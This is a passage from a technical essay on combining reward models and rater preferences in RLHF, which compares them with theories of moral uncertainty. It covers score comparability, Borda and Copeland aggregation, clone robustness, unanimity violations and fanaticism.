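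Some philosophers look for a common scale in what moral theories share. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* limits this approach to classes of theories with common principles. Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) derives comparisons from the content of the theories, including the claims that justify their verdicts.

What counts as shared is hard to define. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested finding a set of options that two theories score in the same proportions and treating those differences as equal. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can give two exchange rates for the same pair of theories. Their example compares utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. This one does so by valuing a life at the square root of its length. Both theories imply that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving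 one. If Annie and Betty are 16 and would live to 25 if saved, saving one of them is worth 9 points under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 point under prioritarianism. If they are 64 and would live to 73, it is worth 9 points and about 0.54. One prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 17 in the second. Sepielli later withdrew the proposal because of this problem.

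MacAskill and colleagues prefer a universal scale, on which choiceworthiness resembles mass. Two physical theories can meaningfully disagree about an object's mass because mass is a property of the object, not just a way of ordering objects. If choiceworthiness is also a property, two moral theories can rank all options identically and still differ in how much is at stake. In their example, Sophie used to value her friends' welfare above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She may have decided that her friends matter less than she thought or that strangers matter more. The two views agree on every ranking, but more is at stake on the second, which MacAskill and colleagues call an amplified version of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what evidence could favour one version over the other. MacAskill and colleagues suggest spreading one's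 credence over several versions, since some are clearly less plausible than others.

Constructivists such as Stefan Riedener think that comparisons between theories result from deliberating about how to act under moral uncertainty, and don't exist beforehand. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory that favours A and 90% in a theory that favours B. If careful deliberation leads to A, then for constructivists that choice makes the difference between the options at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. MacAskill and colleagues object that people judge the stakes first and then decide how to act. For example, someone with 20% credence in a strict duty to relieve poverty concludes that she should donate because the stakes seem so much higher if the duty exists.

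### Which comparisons each rule needs

Rules for combining scores differ in the comparisons they require. In the medical example, W has a weight of only 0.1, but its unit can make any of the three responses win:

| W's scores multiplied by | Mean of A (full answer) | Mean of B (answer with warnings) | Mean of C (refusal) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 | C |
| 0.5 | −1.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 | B |
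| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.9 | A |

W's preferences are the same in every row, including the ratios between its score differences. The weighted mean therefore requires unit comparability but not level comparability. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores changes every response's mean by the same amount.

The worst-case rule needs members' score levels to be comparable, because it finds a response's lowest score by comparing one member's score with another's. It doesn't need differences between scores to be comparable, because it never adds or subtracts scores. If a developer applied the same increasing function to every member's scores, the rule would make the same choice. The median, which takes the middle score, also needs comparable levels.

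The uncertainty-penalized rule needs both, because it averages the scores and also measures how far apart they are. Suppose one member scores response x at 0.4 and response y at 0, while another scores both at 0. With a penalty of half the variance, x wins by 0.18 to 0. Now add 4 to both of the first member's scores. Response x then has scores of 4.4 and 0, for a penalized score of −0.22, and y has scores of 4 and 0, for a penalized score of 0. So y wins, even though the first member still prefers x and the second is still indifferent.

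| Rule | Comparable units | Comparable levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Needed | Not needed |
| Worst case | Not needed | Needed |
| Median | Not needed | Needed |
| Uncertainty-penalized | Needed | Needed |
| Counting each member's preferences | Not needed | Not needed |

MacAskill and colleagues discuss only comparisons of units. Their arguments therefore give no direct support to a worst-case rule, even if they succeed.

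### The constant that comparisons leave free

Bradley-Terry training does not make the levels of different members' scores comparable, because comparisons cannot fix a zero point. If r(x, y) is a reward model's score for response y to prompt x, then adding any quantity C(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged, since C(x) cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. C(x) can differ for every prompt, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts. A developer therefore cannot remove it by subtracting one number from all of a member's scores.

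In the medical example, adding 30 to W's scores is a change of this kind. It turns −60, −20 and 0 into −30, 10 and 30:

| Rule | A (full answer) | B (answer with warnings) | C (refusal) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, original scores | −4.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 | C |
| Mean, 30 added to W | −1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | C |
| Worst case, original scores | −60 | −20 | −1 | C |
| Worst case, 30 added to W | −30 | 1 | −1 | B |

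The mean's choice stays the same, but the worst-case rule switches from the refusal to the answer with warnings, even though no annotator has changed a verdict. If training had instead put W's scores 2 points lower than in the original table, W would give every response its lowest score, so W alone would determine the choice. If training had put them 61 points higher, W would never give the lowest score and would have no effect on the choice.

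The unweighted median selects B on the original scores. Adding 3 to all of V's scores makes it select A, even though V scores B highest.

Eisenstein and colleagues noticed this problem when they built their ensembles, and they call the median and minimum "meaningless" if different reward models settle on different constants. Their solution is to add a small penalty to the training loss for each compared pair:

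η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here η is a small positive number. Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the fit, so even a small penalty moves them until the compared responses have an average score of about zero. A score of 2 then means a response is two points better than the average response that annotators compared for that prompt.

This is probably enough for a seed ensemble, because the members estimate the same quality and share a reference point, having learned from the same pairs. If one member scores a response much lower than the others do, it rates that response lower relative to the same alternatives, and a cautious developer has reason to pay attention.

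For groups of raters, the penalty sets the zero point only by convention. One group may find every response to a prompt acceptable, and another may find every response offensive. The penalty pulls both groups' average scores to zero, so a rule based on the worst-off group will treat them as equally well off on average. The zero point also depends on which responses are in the data. In the medical example, the choice between B and C can depend on whether annotators judged A, the full answer. If they compared all three responses equally often and each member's average is set to zero, the lowest scores are 0.33 for B and −1.67 for C, so the worst-case rule chooses B. If they compared only B and C, the lowest scores are −10 for B and −1 for C, so the rule chooses C, the refusal.

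As Eisenstein and colleagues explain, reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is accurate, don't have a free constant. A score of zero therefore has a definite meaning, such as even odds that the summary is accurate. But scores that represent the same probability don't necessarily represent the same level of value, since even odds of a small inaccuracy may matter much less than even odds of a dangerous instruction.

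### Rater noise as the unit of reward

Comparisons do fix the unit of a reward model's scores, but the unit comes from how consistently people choose. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from a standard account of choice in which a rater assigns each response a utility u, and random noise disturbs the utilities whenever the rater compares two responses. The probability of preferring y to y′ is then

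σ((u(x, y) − u(x, y′)) / τ)

where τ is the noise temperature. A rater with a low temperature nearly always picks the response with the higher utility, and a rater with a high temperature often picks the other one. The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate term for noise, so a reward model fitted to this rater's choices learns

r(x, y) = u(x, y) / τ + C(x)

Every score difference is the rater's utility difference divided by the rater's noise. Suppose two raters each have a true utility difference of 1 between two responses, but different noise temperatures:

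| Rater | True difference | Noise temperature | Picks the preferred response | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0.5 | 88% of the time | 2 |
| Wavering | 1 | 2 | 62% of the time | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the steady rater has four times as much influence on the mean as the wavering one. If the two want opposite things, the mean favours the steady rater's choice by 0.75 points. If the steady rater stands for 20% of the population and the wavering one for 80%, their weighted gaps are both 0.4, so the mean favours neither choice.

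Dong and colleagues set τ to 1 for everybody to simplify their analysis. This does no harm in their study, which is about how well any single reward can fit pooled choices. In an ensemble meant to weigh people's interests, the same choice would ignore the differences that determine how much influence each person has.

More comparisons would not solve the problem, because doubling both a rater's utilities and noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. No set of comparisons can therefore distinguish a rater who cares a lot but judges carelessly from one who cares little but judges carefully. Sophie's two moral views pose the same problem, since they rank everything identically and differ only in the stakes. Even saying that both raters have a true difference of 1 assumes a common scale for their utilities, which the data cannot provide.

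Whether the steady rater should have more influence depends on what the scores represent. If both raters are judging whether a summary is accurate, the one who contradicts themselves less is usually the better judge, so giving them more influence is reasonable, although this also favors a rater who is consistently wrong. If the scores represent what people want, consistency is a poor guide to how much they care. Raters may be steady because they work slowly, know the subject, or have a preference that is easy to apply. For example, a rater who wants short film reviews can check length at a glance, while one who wants thoughtful reviews has to read them and may choose less consistently despite caring just as much.

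When one reward model represents a whole group, disagreement within the group has the same effect as noise. If 88% of the group's verdicts favour one response over another, the learned gap between their scores is 2. If 62% do, the gap is 0.5. A group whose members think alike therefore gets larger gaps than a divided one, even if its members care no more about the outcome.

### Groups that never waver

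If a share p of a group's verdicts favour one response over another, the gap that fits them best is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)):

| Share of verdicts for the preferred response | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 |
| 100% | No finite value |

Going from one dissenting verdict in a hundred to one in ten thousand doubles the score gap, though the difference hardly matters in practice. If nobody ever dissents, increasing the gap always reduces the training loss, so no finite gap fits best. Dong and colleagues assume in their main theorem that score gaps stay within the log-odds of the choices. They describe this condition as mild, but it sets no limit on the gap when a group is unanimous.

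In a real reward model, something else stops the gap from growing, such as the end of training, the limits of the network, or a penalty on large scores. Suppose a developer adds 0.01 times the squared gap to the loss for each comparison. For a unanimous group, the gap that minimizes the loss is then about 2.8. With a coefficient of 0.001, it is about 4.7. The group's influence on this pair therefore depends on a technical setting unrelated to what its members want. The penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues doesn't help, because it applies to the sum of the two scores, which is zero for 50 and −50 as well as for 1 and −1.

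Annotators are most likely to be unanimous on questions where their group has firm rules. If every annotator in a safety group rejects any answer about overdoses, the comparisons show that the group is certain, but not whether it considers such an answer slightly inappropriate or catastrophic.

### Just-noticeable differences

Economists faced the same question when they tried to add up different people's utilities. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count equally for everyone, and Yew-Kwang Ng later based a utilitarian measure of social welfare on a similar idea. One advantage of this unit is that an observer can tell from people's behaviour which differences they notice. The proposal also has some moral appeal, since people who can't tell two outcomes apart seem to lose little when they get the worse one.

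Bradley-Terry training amounts to adopting this proposal, whether or not the developer intends it. If a noticeable difference is one where a rater picks the better response 75% of the time, it always corresponds to 1.1 points of reward. The ensemble therefore treats a true difference of 0.55 for the steady rater above as equal to a true difference of 2.2 for the wavering rater.

Critics object that a person can notice a difference without caring about it. A wine expert may distinguish twenty grades of quality where a casual drinker distinguishes three, but the expert does not necessarily gain several times as much from moving from the worst bottle to the best. The objection is stronger for annotators. Edgeworth's unit was supposed to reflect a person's capacity for pleasure, whereas an annotator's consistency also depends on tiredness, pay, the clarity of the instructions and the time allowed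 for each comparison.

### Asking for ratings instead

Asking raters instead for numbers on a shared scale, such as 0 to 100, does not make their scores comparable, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) explain in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. One rater may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Both have followed the instructions, but their scores don't show whether the second rater saw better texts or is more generous.

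Averaging ratings on a scale with a few fixed points, such as 1 to 3, treats the steps between points as equal, but a rater may regard the step from 1 to 2 as larger than the step from 2 to 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers using such scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason. Even if the steps are equal, rounding to whole points can reverse a preference between two systems of similar quality.

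Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on a result by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who showed that averaging people's utilities is legitimate if everyone agrees on which outcome is best and which is worst, and gives these two outcomes the same two values. In machine translation, evaluators might achieve this by showing all raters a correct and an incorrect translation. In open-ended tasks such as storytelling, there is no single best response to show them. A shared reference text for the middle of the scale is not enough, because one point could still represent a larger difference in utility for one rater than for another. Evaluators can instead rescale each rater's ratings to the same spread, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt that this solves the problem in general.

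The condition also fails for groups with different values. For instance, the two groups in Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment would not have chosen the same review as the best. Even where groups agree on the best and worst responses, giving those responses the same scores for everyone assumes that nobody has more to gain from the best response, or more to lose from the worst, than anybody else.

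Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose instead that each annotator read some output from two systems and estimate the probability of preferring one system's text to the other's. They tested this on stories by four sizes of the language model GPT-3 and by people. They expected annotators to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to those of the smallest model, and to be unable to tell human stories from those of the largest. The new method produced all five expected results, while averaging ratings on a five-point scale produced only two. Probabilities mean the same thing for every annotator, so they are easy to average. But the method doesn't record how strong a preference is. An annotator who slightly prefers one system's stories every time gives the same answer as one who loves them and hates the alternatives.

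### Setting the exchange rate by its results

In a weighted mean, a member's weight and the unit of its scores affect the result only through their product. Multiplying a member's scores by ten and dividing its weight by ten changes nothing. So when developers try several weights for helpfulness and safety, read the resulting responses and keep the weights they like best, they are also setting the exchange rate between the two scores. This is close to the constructivist position, because the developers judge what the model should do and that judgment determines how the scores compare.

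MacAskill and colleagues' objection has less force here. They argue that decisions should follow from facts about the stakes. But the ratio between the units of two Bradley-Terry reward models mostly reflects how consistently annotators judged helpfulness and safety, so a developer who overrides it isn't ignoring a moral fact.

The method has a limit that resembles the case of Annie and Betty. Annotators may be more consistent about medical questions than about poetry, so an exchange rate that gives good results on one kind of prompt can be wrong for another. Testing the weights on several kinds of prompt would reveal the problem, but a single set of weights may not fix it.

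Tuning is harder to defend when the members are groups of people. A developer could ask every group to judge the same reference pairs and rescale the scores so that the gap within each pair is the same for every group, as philosophers do when they look for content that theories share. This works only for pairs the groups agree on, and it assumes that they care about those pairs equally. If the developer instead adjusts the weights until the results look right, the weights no longer reflect each group's share of the population, and the developer's own view of a good response determines how much influence each group has.

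## A single reward model trained on many raters

Developers can avoid comparing the scores of different ensemble members by pooling every rater's comparisons and training one reward model on them, as standard RLHF does. Raters give comparisons instead of scores, so nobody has to decide how to convert one rater's points into another's. The model's scores still have to balance the preferences of raters who disagree, and in the ideal case they follow a voting rule called the Borda rule.

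### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

Take one prompt and a finite set of candidate responses, and let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. To isolate the effect of pooling, suppose that the developer has enough comparisons to know every P(y, z) exactly, and that the network can give each response any score, whatever it gives the others. Suppose also that each compared pair consists of two independent draws from one distribution D over responses. Halpern and colleagues prove the result for this setting. Training minimizes

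L(r) = −E[P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))]

where y and z are the two draws. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For a given response y, that derivative is proportional to

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] − E[P(y, z)]

where both averages run over z. The first term is the rate at which y should beat a random response according to the fitted scores. The second is the rate at which it really does, which is its Borda score. If r* stands for the fitted scores, then

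E[σ(r*(y) − r*(z))] = Borda(y)

Let f(t) = E[σ(t − r*(z))], the predicted win rate of a response with score t. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because each term in the average does. Since Borda(y) = f(r*(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

The proof holds even if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters incorrectly and they agree about nothing. It requires a minimum with finite scores, which doesn't exist if, for example, one response wins every comparison.

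The equation in the middle of the proof is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo and list several rediscoveries, including one by Bradley and Terry. All of this work assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was correct. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024).

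In the medical example, suppose that U, V and W are now groups making up 60%, 30% and 10% of raters, and that each rater always marks the response their group scores higher. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each response to each other one:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | – | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| B (answer with warnings) | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 1.3 |
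| C (refusal) | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |

Dividing the totals by two, the number of opponents, gives the average shares. A wins, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C scores of about 2.4, 2.0 and 0. If the base model produces the three responses equally often, then after RLHF with β = 1 the model answers in full 55% of the time and refuses 5% of the time, compared with 54% refusals when the reward was the weighted mean of the members' scores.

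W's extreme scores have no effect here, because a rater can add at most one vote to a response in each comparison. The same limit applies if raters choose with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to their scores. A strong preference then counts for more than a weak one, but only until the probability gets close to 1. A still wins under this rule, by 1.31 to 1.27.

The Borda rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them. Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses x, y, z and the other 49% rank them y, z, x. The Borda scores are 1.02 for x, 1.49 for y and 0.49 for z, so y wins although a majority prefers x. That may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks y last. Halpern and colleagues note that critics of the rule object that it rewards blandness.

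### A rule that philosophers chose on purpose

MacAskill and colleagues recommend almost the same rule for moral theories that only rank the options. Kant's ethics may be one such theory. It treats murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it doesn't seem to imply that either gap is larger than the other. MacAskill and colleagues define an option's Borda score under a theory as the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Their rule weights each score by the credence in that theory and chooses the option with the highest total. When there are no ties, this gives the same ranking as counting wins.

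One of their cases concerns Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him:

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

The theory Julia finds most credible favours a conviction, but she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. Scoring each option by the number of others it beats, weighted by her credence in each theory, gives the retrial 1.34, an acquittal 0.96 and a conviction 0.70.

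A retrial would also win under any rule that always picks an option that beats each of the others by majority, if one exists. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such rules, because raising one's credence in a theory can make the result worse according to that theory. They show this with a military commander who has four plans and divides her credence among five theories. A popular rule of this kind picks the plan whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which is plan D. When new arguments raise her credence from 1/16 to 1/4 in a theory that ranks D above B, the rule picks B instead. Under the Borda rule, the same change moves the choice from A, which this theory ranks last, to D.

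This argument also applies to reward models. If a developer recruits more raters with a particular view, the resulting reward model shouldn't suit those raters less. Standard training therefore comes close to a rule that philosophers chose, and it has at least one of the advantages that led them to choose it.

However, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule only when theories provide just rankings, and they object to it when more is known. Suppose one theory scores three options at 10, 9 and 0, another scores them at 0, 90 and 100, and each theory has a credence of 50%. The middle option is nearly the best on both theories, but all three options tie under the Borda rule. Raters usually care more about some choices than others, so the rule may discard important information about their preferences.

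Raters can also misreport their preferences. MacAskill and colleagues set this problem aside because theories can't misreport their rankings. In the medical example, V's raters want B to win. If they falsely marked the refusal as better than the full answer, A's total would fall from 1.5 to 1.2, and B would win with 1.3.

### Near-copies of a response

A Borda score also depends on which other responses are in the set. Suppose the developer adds B′, a copy of the answer with warnings that contains a typing error. Every rater ranks it just below B:

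| Response | Total without B′ | Total with B′ |
|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| B (answer with warnings) | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| B′ (B with a typing error) | – | 1.3 |
| C (refusal) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

B now wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to B and no rater's preferences have changed. Every rater prefers B to its flawed copy, which adds 1 to B's score, while only 60% prefer A to the copy, which adds 0.6 to A's. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding a losing response changed which of the others wins.

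Copies that tie with the original can have a similar effect. In a trolley problem that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch, or push a large man onto the track. Counting wins minus losses, weighted by her credences, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 0.5 to 0.4. If she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, and every theory ranks the two equally, doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5.

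Their solution gives every option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. An option's Borda score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. Splitting an option splits its size, so having two ways to flick the switch makes no difference.

Somebody still has to determine the sizes and the set of options, and moral uncertainty and RLHF differ most in how this is done. For MacAskill and colleagues, the set consists of the options open to the decision-maker. They have considered using all conceivable options instead and are not confident in their choice, but either way the set is meant to reflect the decision. In RLHF, the set consists of the responses the developer happened to sample for annotation, and a response's size is how often it appeared in comparisons. These samples usually come from a language model, which may produce one answer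 in dozens of paraphrases and another only once. The learned ranking can therefore depend on how a language model tends to phrase its answers, and that model is an earlier one than the model being trained.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang address this problem in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which Halpern and colleagues summarize. The paper calls a training method robust to approximate clones if, when a near-copy of a response is added, the copy and the original get nearly the same score and the scores of all other responses barely change. It shows that standard Bradley-Terry training does not meet this definition. The paper's alternative places the responses in a mathematical space and weights each one by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response, so responses in crowded regions get small weights. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the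 two responses' weights, and a small penalty keeps the scores from growing too large.

This is close to the philosophers' solution, but it comes with a proof of robustness. The proof assumes that slightly changing a response only slightly changes the share of raters who prefer it to any other, so raters must be almost evenly split between near-copies. The typing error violates this assumption. If A and C each have a weight of a third and B and B′ share the remaining third, B still beats A by 0.683 to 0.667, counting each response as tied with itself. If raters were evenly split between B and B′, A would win by 0.667 to 0.6.

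The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance between responses. Two answers that recommend 400 and 4,000 milligrams of a painkiller differ by one digit, and a measure based on wording might treat them as copies. A measure based on medical consequences would not, but someone would have to build it. Duplicate ensemble members are a separate problem because they distort the members' weights instead of the set of responses.

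### Labels decided by majority vote

When several annotators judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's verdict and treat the rest as noise. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. The proof above still applies as long as something keeps the scores finite, but every P(y, z) is now 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the share of other responses that it beats by majority. The Copeland rule ranks responses by that share.

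In the medical example, A beats both other responses by majority, and it beats all three after the developer adds B′, so the copy no longer changes the result. Nor does it change if V's raters lie about A and C, since A still beats C by 60% to 40%. But the 60% of raters in U now decide every comparison, and V and W have no influence. The Copeland rule also always picks a response that beats every other by majority, if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject rules that do this, so a developer who cleans up labels by majority vote has moved away from the rule they recommend.

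An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose a training loss for developers who want the Copeland rule but have individual labels. The standard loss keeps growing as a network gets a comparison more wrong, whereas theirs levels off. They prove that for any single pair, the fitted model gives the higher score to the response that most raters prefer. The proof doesn't establish how the loss ranks three or more responses when the pairwise preferences conflict.

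### What comparisons leave out

One response may have a higher Borda score than another and still be worse for the raters as a whole. Assume, for the sake of argument, that utilities are comparable between people and that all raters have the same amount of noise, with a noise temperature of 1. Two very different populations can then produce the same data:

| Population | Share who prefer x to y | Average utility of x minus y |
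|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers x, by 0.41 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% prefer x by 1.10, and 20% prefer y by 20 | 60% | −3.12 |

In the second population, the 80% pick x three times out of four and the other raters never pick it, which gives 60% overall. If the aim is to maximize total utility, choosing x is right for the first population and wrong for the second. But the pooled comparisons are identical, so the developer cannot tell from them which population it is. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem arises whenever the probability of choosing a response is not a linear function of the difference in utility.

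How much welfare can a developer lose because of this? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang derive bounds in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). In their model, as Halpern and colleagues present it, every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater picks y over z with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

A larger η means raters choose more consistently. The distortion of a rule is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean the rule always achieves the highest possible average utility.

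For large η, always giving the response with the highest Borda score has a distortion of at least about η, and possibly as much as a multiple of η². If each rater contributes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Randomized rules called maximal lotteries reach this limit. If these approximations held exactly at η = 20, the best possible rule could still yield only a tenth of the achievable welfare, and the Borda rule a twentieth or less. These figures are for the least favourable population, and a typical one may lose far less.

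More consistent raters make the guarantee worse because their labels reveal less about how strong their preferences are. At η = 20, a rater who gains 0.5 from the better response and one who gains 1 both pick it practically every time, so their labels look the same. At η = 2, the first would pick it 73% of the time and the second 88%.

Other ways of collecting data can recover some of what is missing. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the kinds of rater in the population and their proportions, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses also helps, and recording how long they take to decide may help too. All of these methods require keeping track of which verdicts belong together, and pooling discards that information.

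### Overruling a unanimous preference

If the network can score every response independently, the fitted scores respect unanimity. When every rater prefers y to z, y beats each third response at least as often as z does and also beats z, so y has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that such a reward model can go against a preference that every rater shares. In their counterexample, the reward is linear, which means it is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how it works. To make it concrete, let the features be detail and warmth, and take three responses:

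| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of raters value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the responses a, b, c from best to worst. The others want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they rank them c, b, a. The raters split two to one on every pair, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly, 0.47 points apart. Response a has one more unit of detail than b, and b has one more unit of both detail and warmth than c. Since both gaps are 0.47 points, the fitted reward must give detail a weight of 0.47 and warmth a weight of zero.

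Suppose we add a near-copy of each response, and the copy of c has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth. All raters prefer this copy to c, the first group because the added warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the second because it prefers less detail. But the copies are so close to the originals that they barely change the reward model's fit, so the model scores the copy below c.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget. Large weights increase the loss when raters disagree, because any large gap in scores contradicts some of them. The loss is lowest when the weights go towards differences that are large or appear in many comparisons, so a small difference may get the wrong sign even if all the raters agree about it. In this example, c outscores its copy by only about 0.005 points, so RLHF would hardly favour it. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show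 that large reversals are common.

A more flexible reward model doesn't restore the guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Three raters and two features are enough in both cases. The proofs place many responses to force the best fit into a particular shape, then add a pair of responses that this shape ranks in the wrong order. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

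Richer features can also increase a reward model's loss. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish different responses, and it shrinks as features are added. The other comes from majority cycles, in which most raters prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, and it can grow as richer features separate responses that previously looked the same. If each majority in such a cycle is two thirds, the three responses have equal Borda scores and therefore equal fitted rewards. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, although raters actually split two to one. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

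Changing the comparisons can make a reward model respect unanimity even where changing the network does not. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Even when both conditions hold, the reward can contradict a majority of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy focus mainly on training in which each "rater" is a written principle, such as being helpful or harmless. Unanimity about a pair of responses is common among three such principles but rare among thousands of people.

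Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, change the fitting method rather than the data. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that makes the corrected scores respect every unanimous preference, and every majority preference that isn't dropped to break a cycle. A solution always exists. But each correction applies to only one response in the training data, so a developer can use only the linear part to score new responses. A second version therefore also penalizes the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong.

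They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements. Each person in a group of five had ranked the same four statements written by a language model. Without its corrections, the linear part reversed 0.44% of unanimous preferences, compared with 2.24% for a linear reward trained in the standard way. It reversed 1.72% of other majority preferences, compared with 22.71% for the standard reward. Both rewards were scored on the same rankings they were fitted to, so the test doesn't show how often either would overrule a unanimous preference between new responses.

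## Fanaticism: low-weight members that decide the outcome

Averaging an ensemble's scores allows W's extreme scores to decide the outcome, while pooling every rater's comparisons prevents this. An aggregation rule is fanatical if it lets a member with extreme scores decide the outcome however low its weight.

In Doug's case the extreme score was infinite, but fanaticism doesn't depend on infinity. Suppose Doug has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a near-absolutist theory about lying. Each life saved counts as 1. On utilitarianism, the lie that saves ten people scores 9.99, because it also does a little harm. On the near-absolutist theory it scores −1,000, even after counting the ten lives. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then

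0.99 × 9.99 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.11

and staying silent scores 0, so Doug must not lie. If his credence in the near-absolutist theory were one in a million, a score of minus ten million would have the same effect.

A low-weight member can also decide the outcome without fanaticism. When the other members are evenly divided, its score is a reasonable way to break the tie. Fanaticism also differs from swamping, since a single extreme score on one prompt is enough to produce it.

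### A robot in a burning building

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) turn the informal idea of fanaticism into a definition in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a smoke-filled hallway, five minutes ahead of the human firefighters, and has time for only one room. The door on the right is open, and the robot detects a collapsed person inside who will die unless it controls the flames. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are at home.

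The robot's utilitarian theory favours the left room, where it can expect to save two people instead of one. Its deontological theory, which is based on duties, treats saving a person in plain and immediate danger as close to an absolute obligation, so it favours the right room:

| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
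| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, as the 1% theory recommends. With these scores, deontology would decide the matter at any credence above one in 9,001.

Szabo and colleagues object to this mainly on democratic grounds. They treat a theory's credence as the degree to which a society endorses it, and they argue that people will not trust a robot that ignores a view nearly all of them hold. This objection is strong if the members of an ensemble are groups of raters, but weaker if the credences are one person's degrees of belief, as in Alice's case.

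The formal definition starts by calling a set of theories dominant if it ranks the options exactly as all the theories together do, while the remaining theories would rank them differently. Deontology is dominant in the robot's case, but a theory that harmlessly breaks a tie is also dominant. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and one scores the two rooms −1 and −2 while the other scores them −2 and −1. A third theory with a credence of 0.01 then settles the choice by scoring the right room one point higher, which seems entirely reasonable.

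Szabo and colleagues therefore define fanaticism as a systematic weakness. A rule is k-fanatical, for some k below one half, if for any existing theories and any options, one could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would be dominant. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k above zero is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God based on a possibly small chance of an infinite reward.

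### Four rules and four theorems

Szabo and colleagues prove one theorem about each of four rules. They assume that units, levels and zero points are comparable across theories, and that a score can be any real number.

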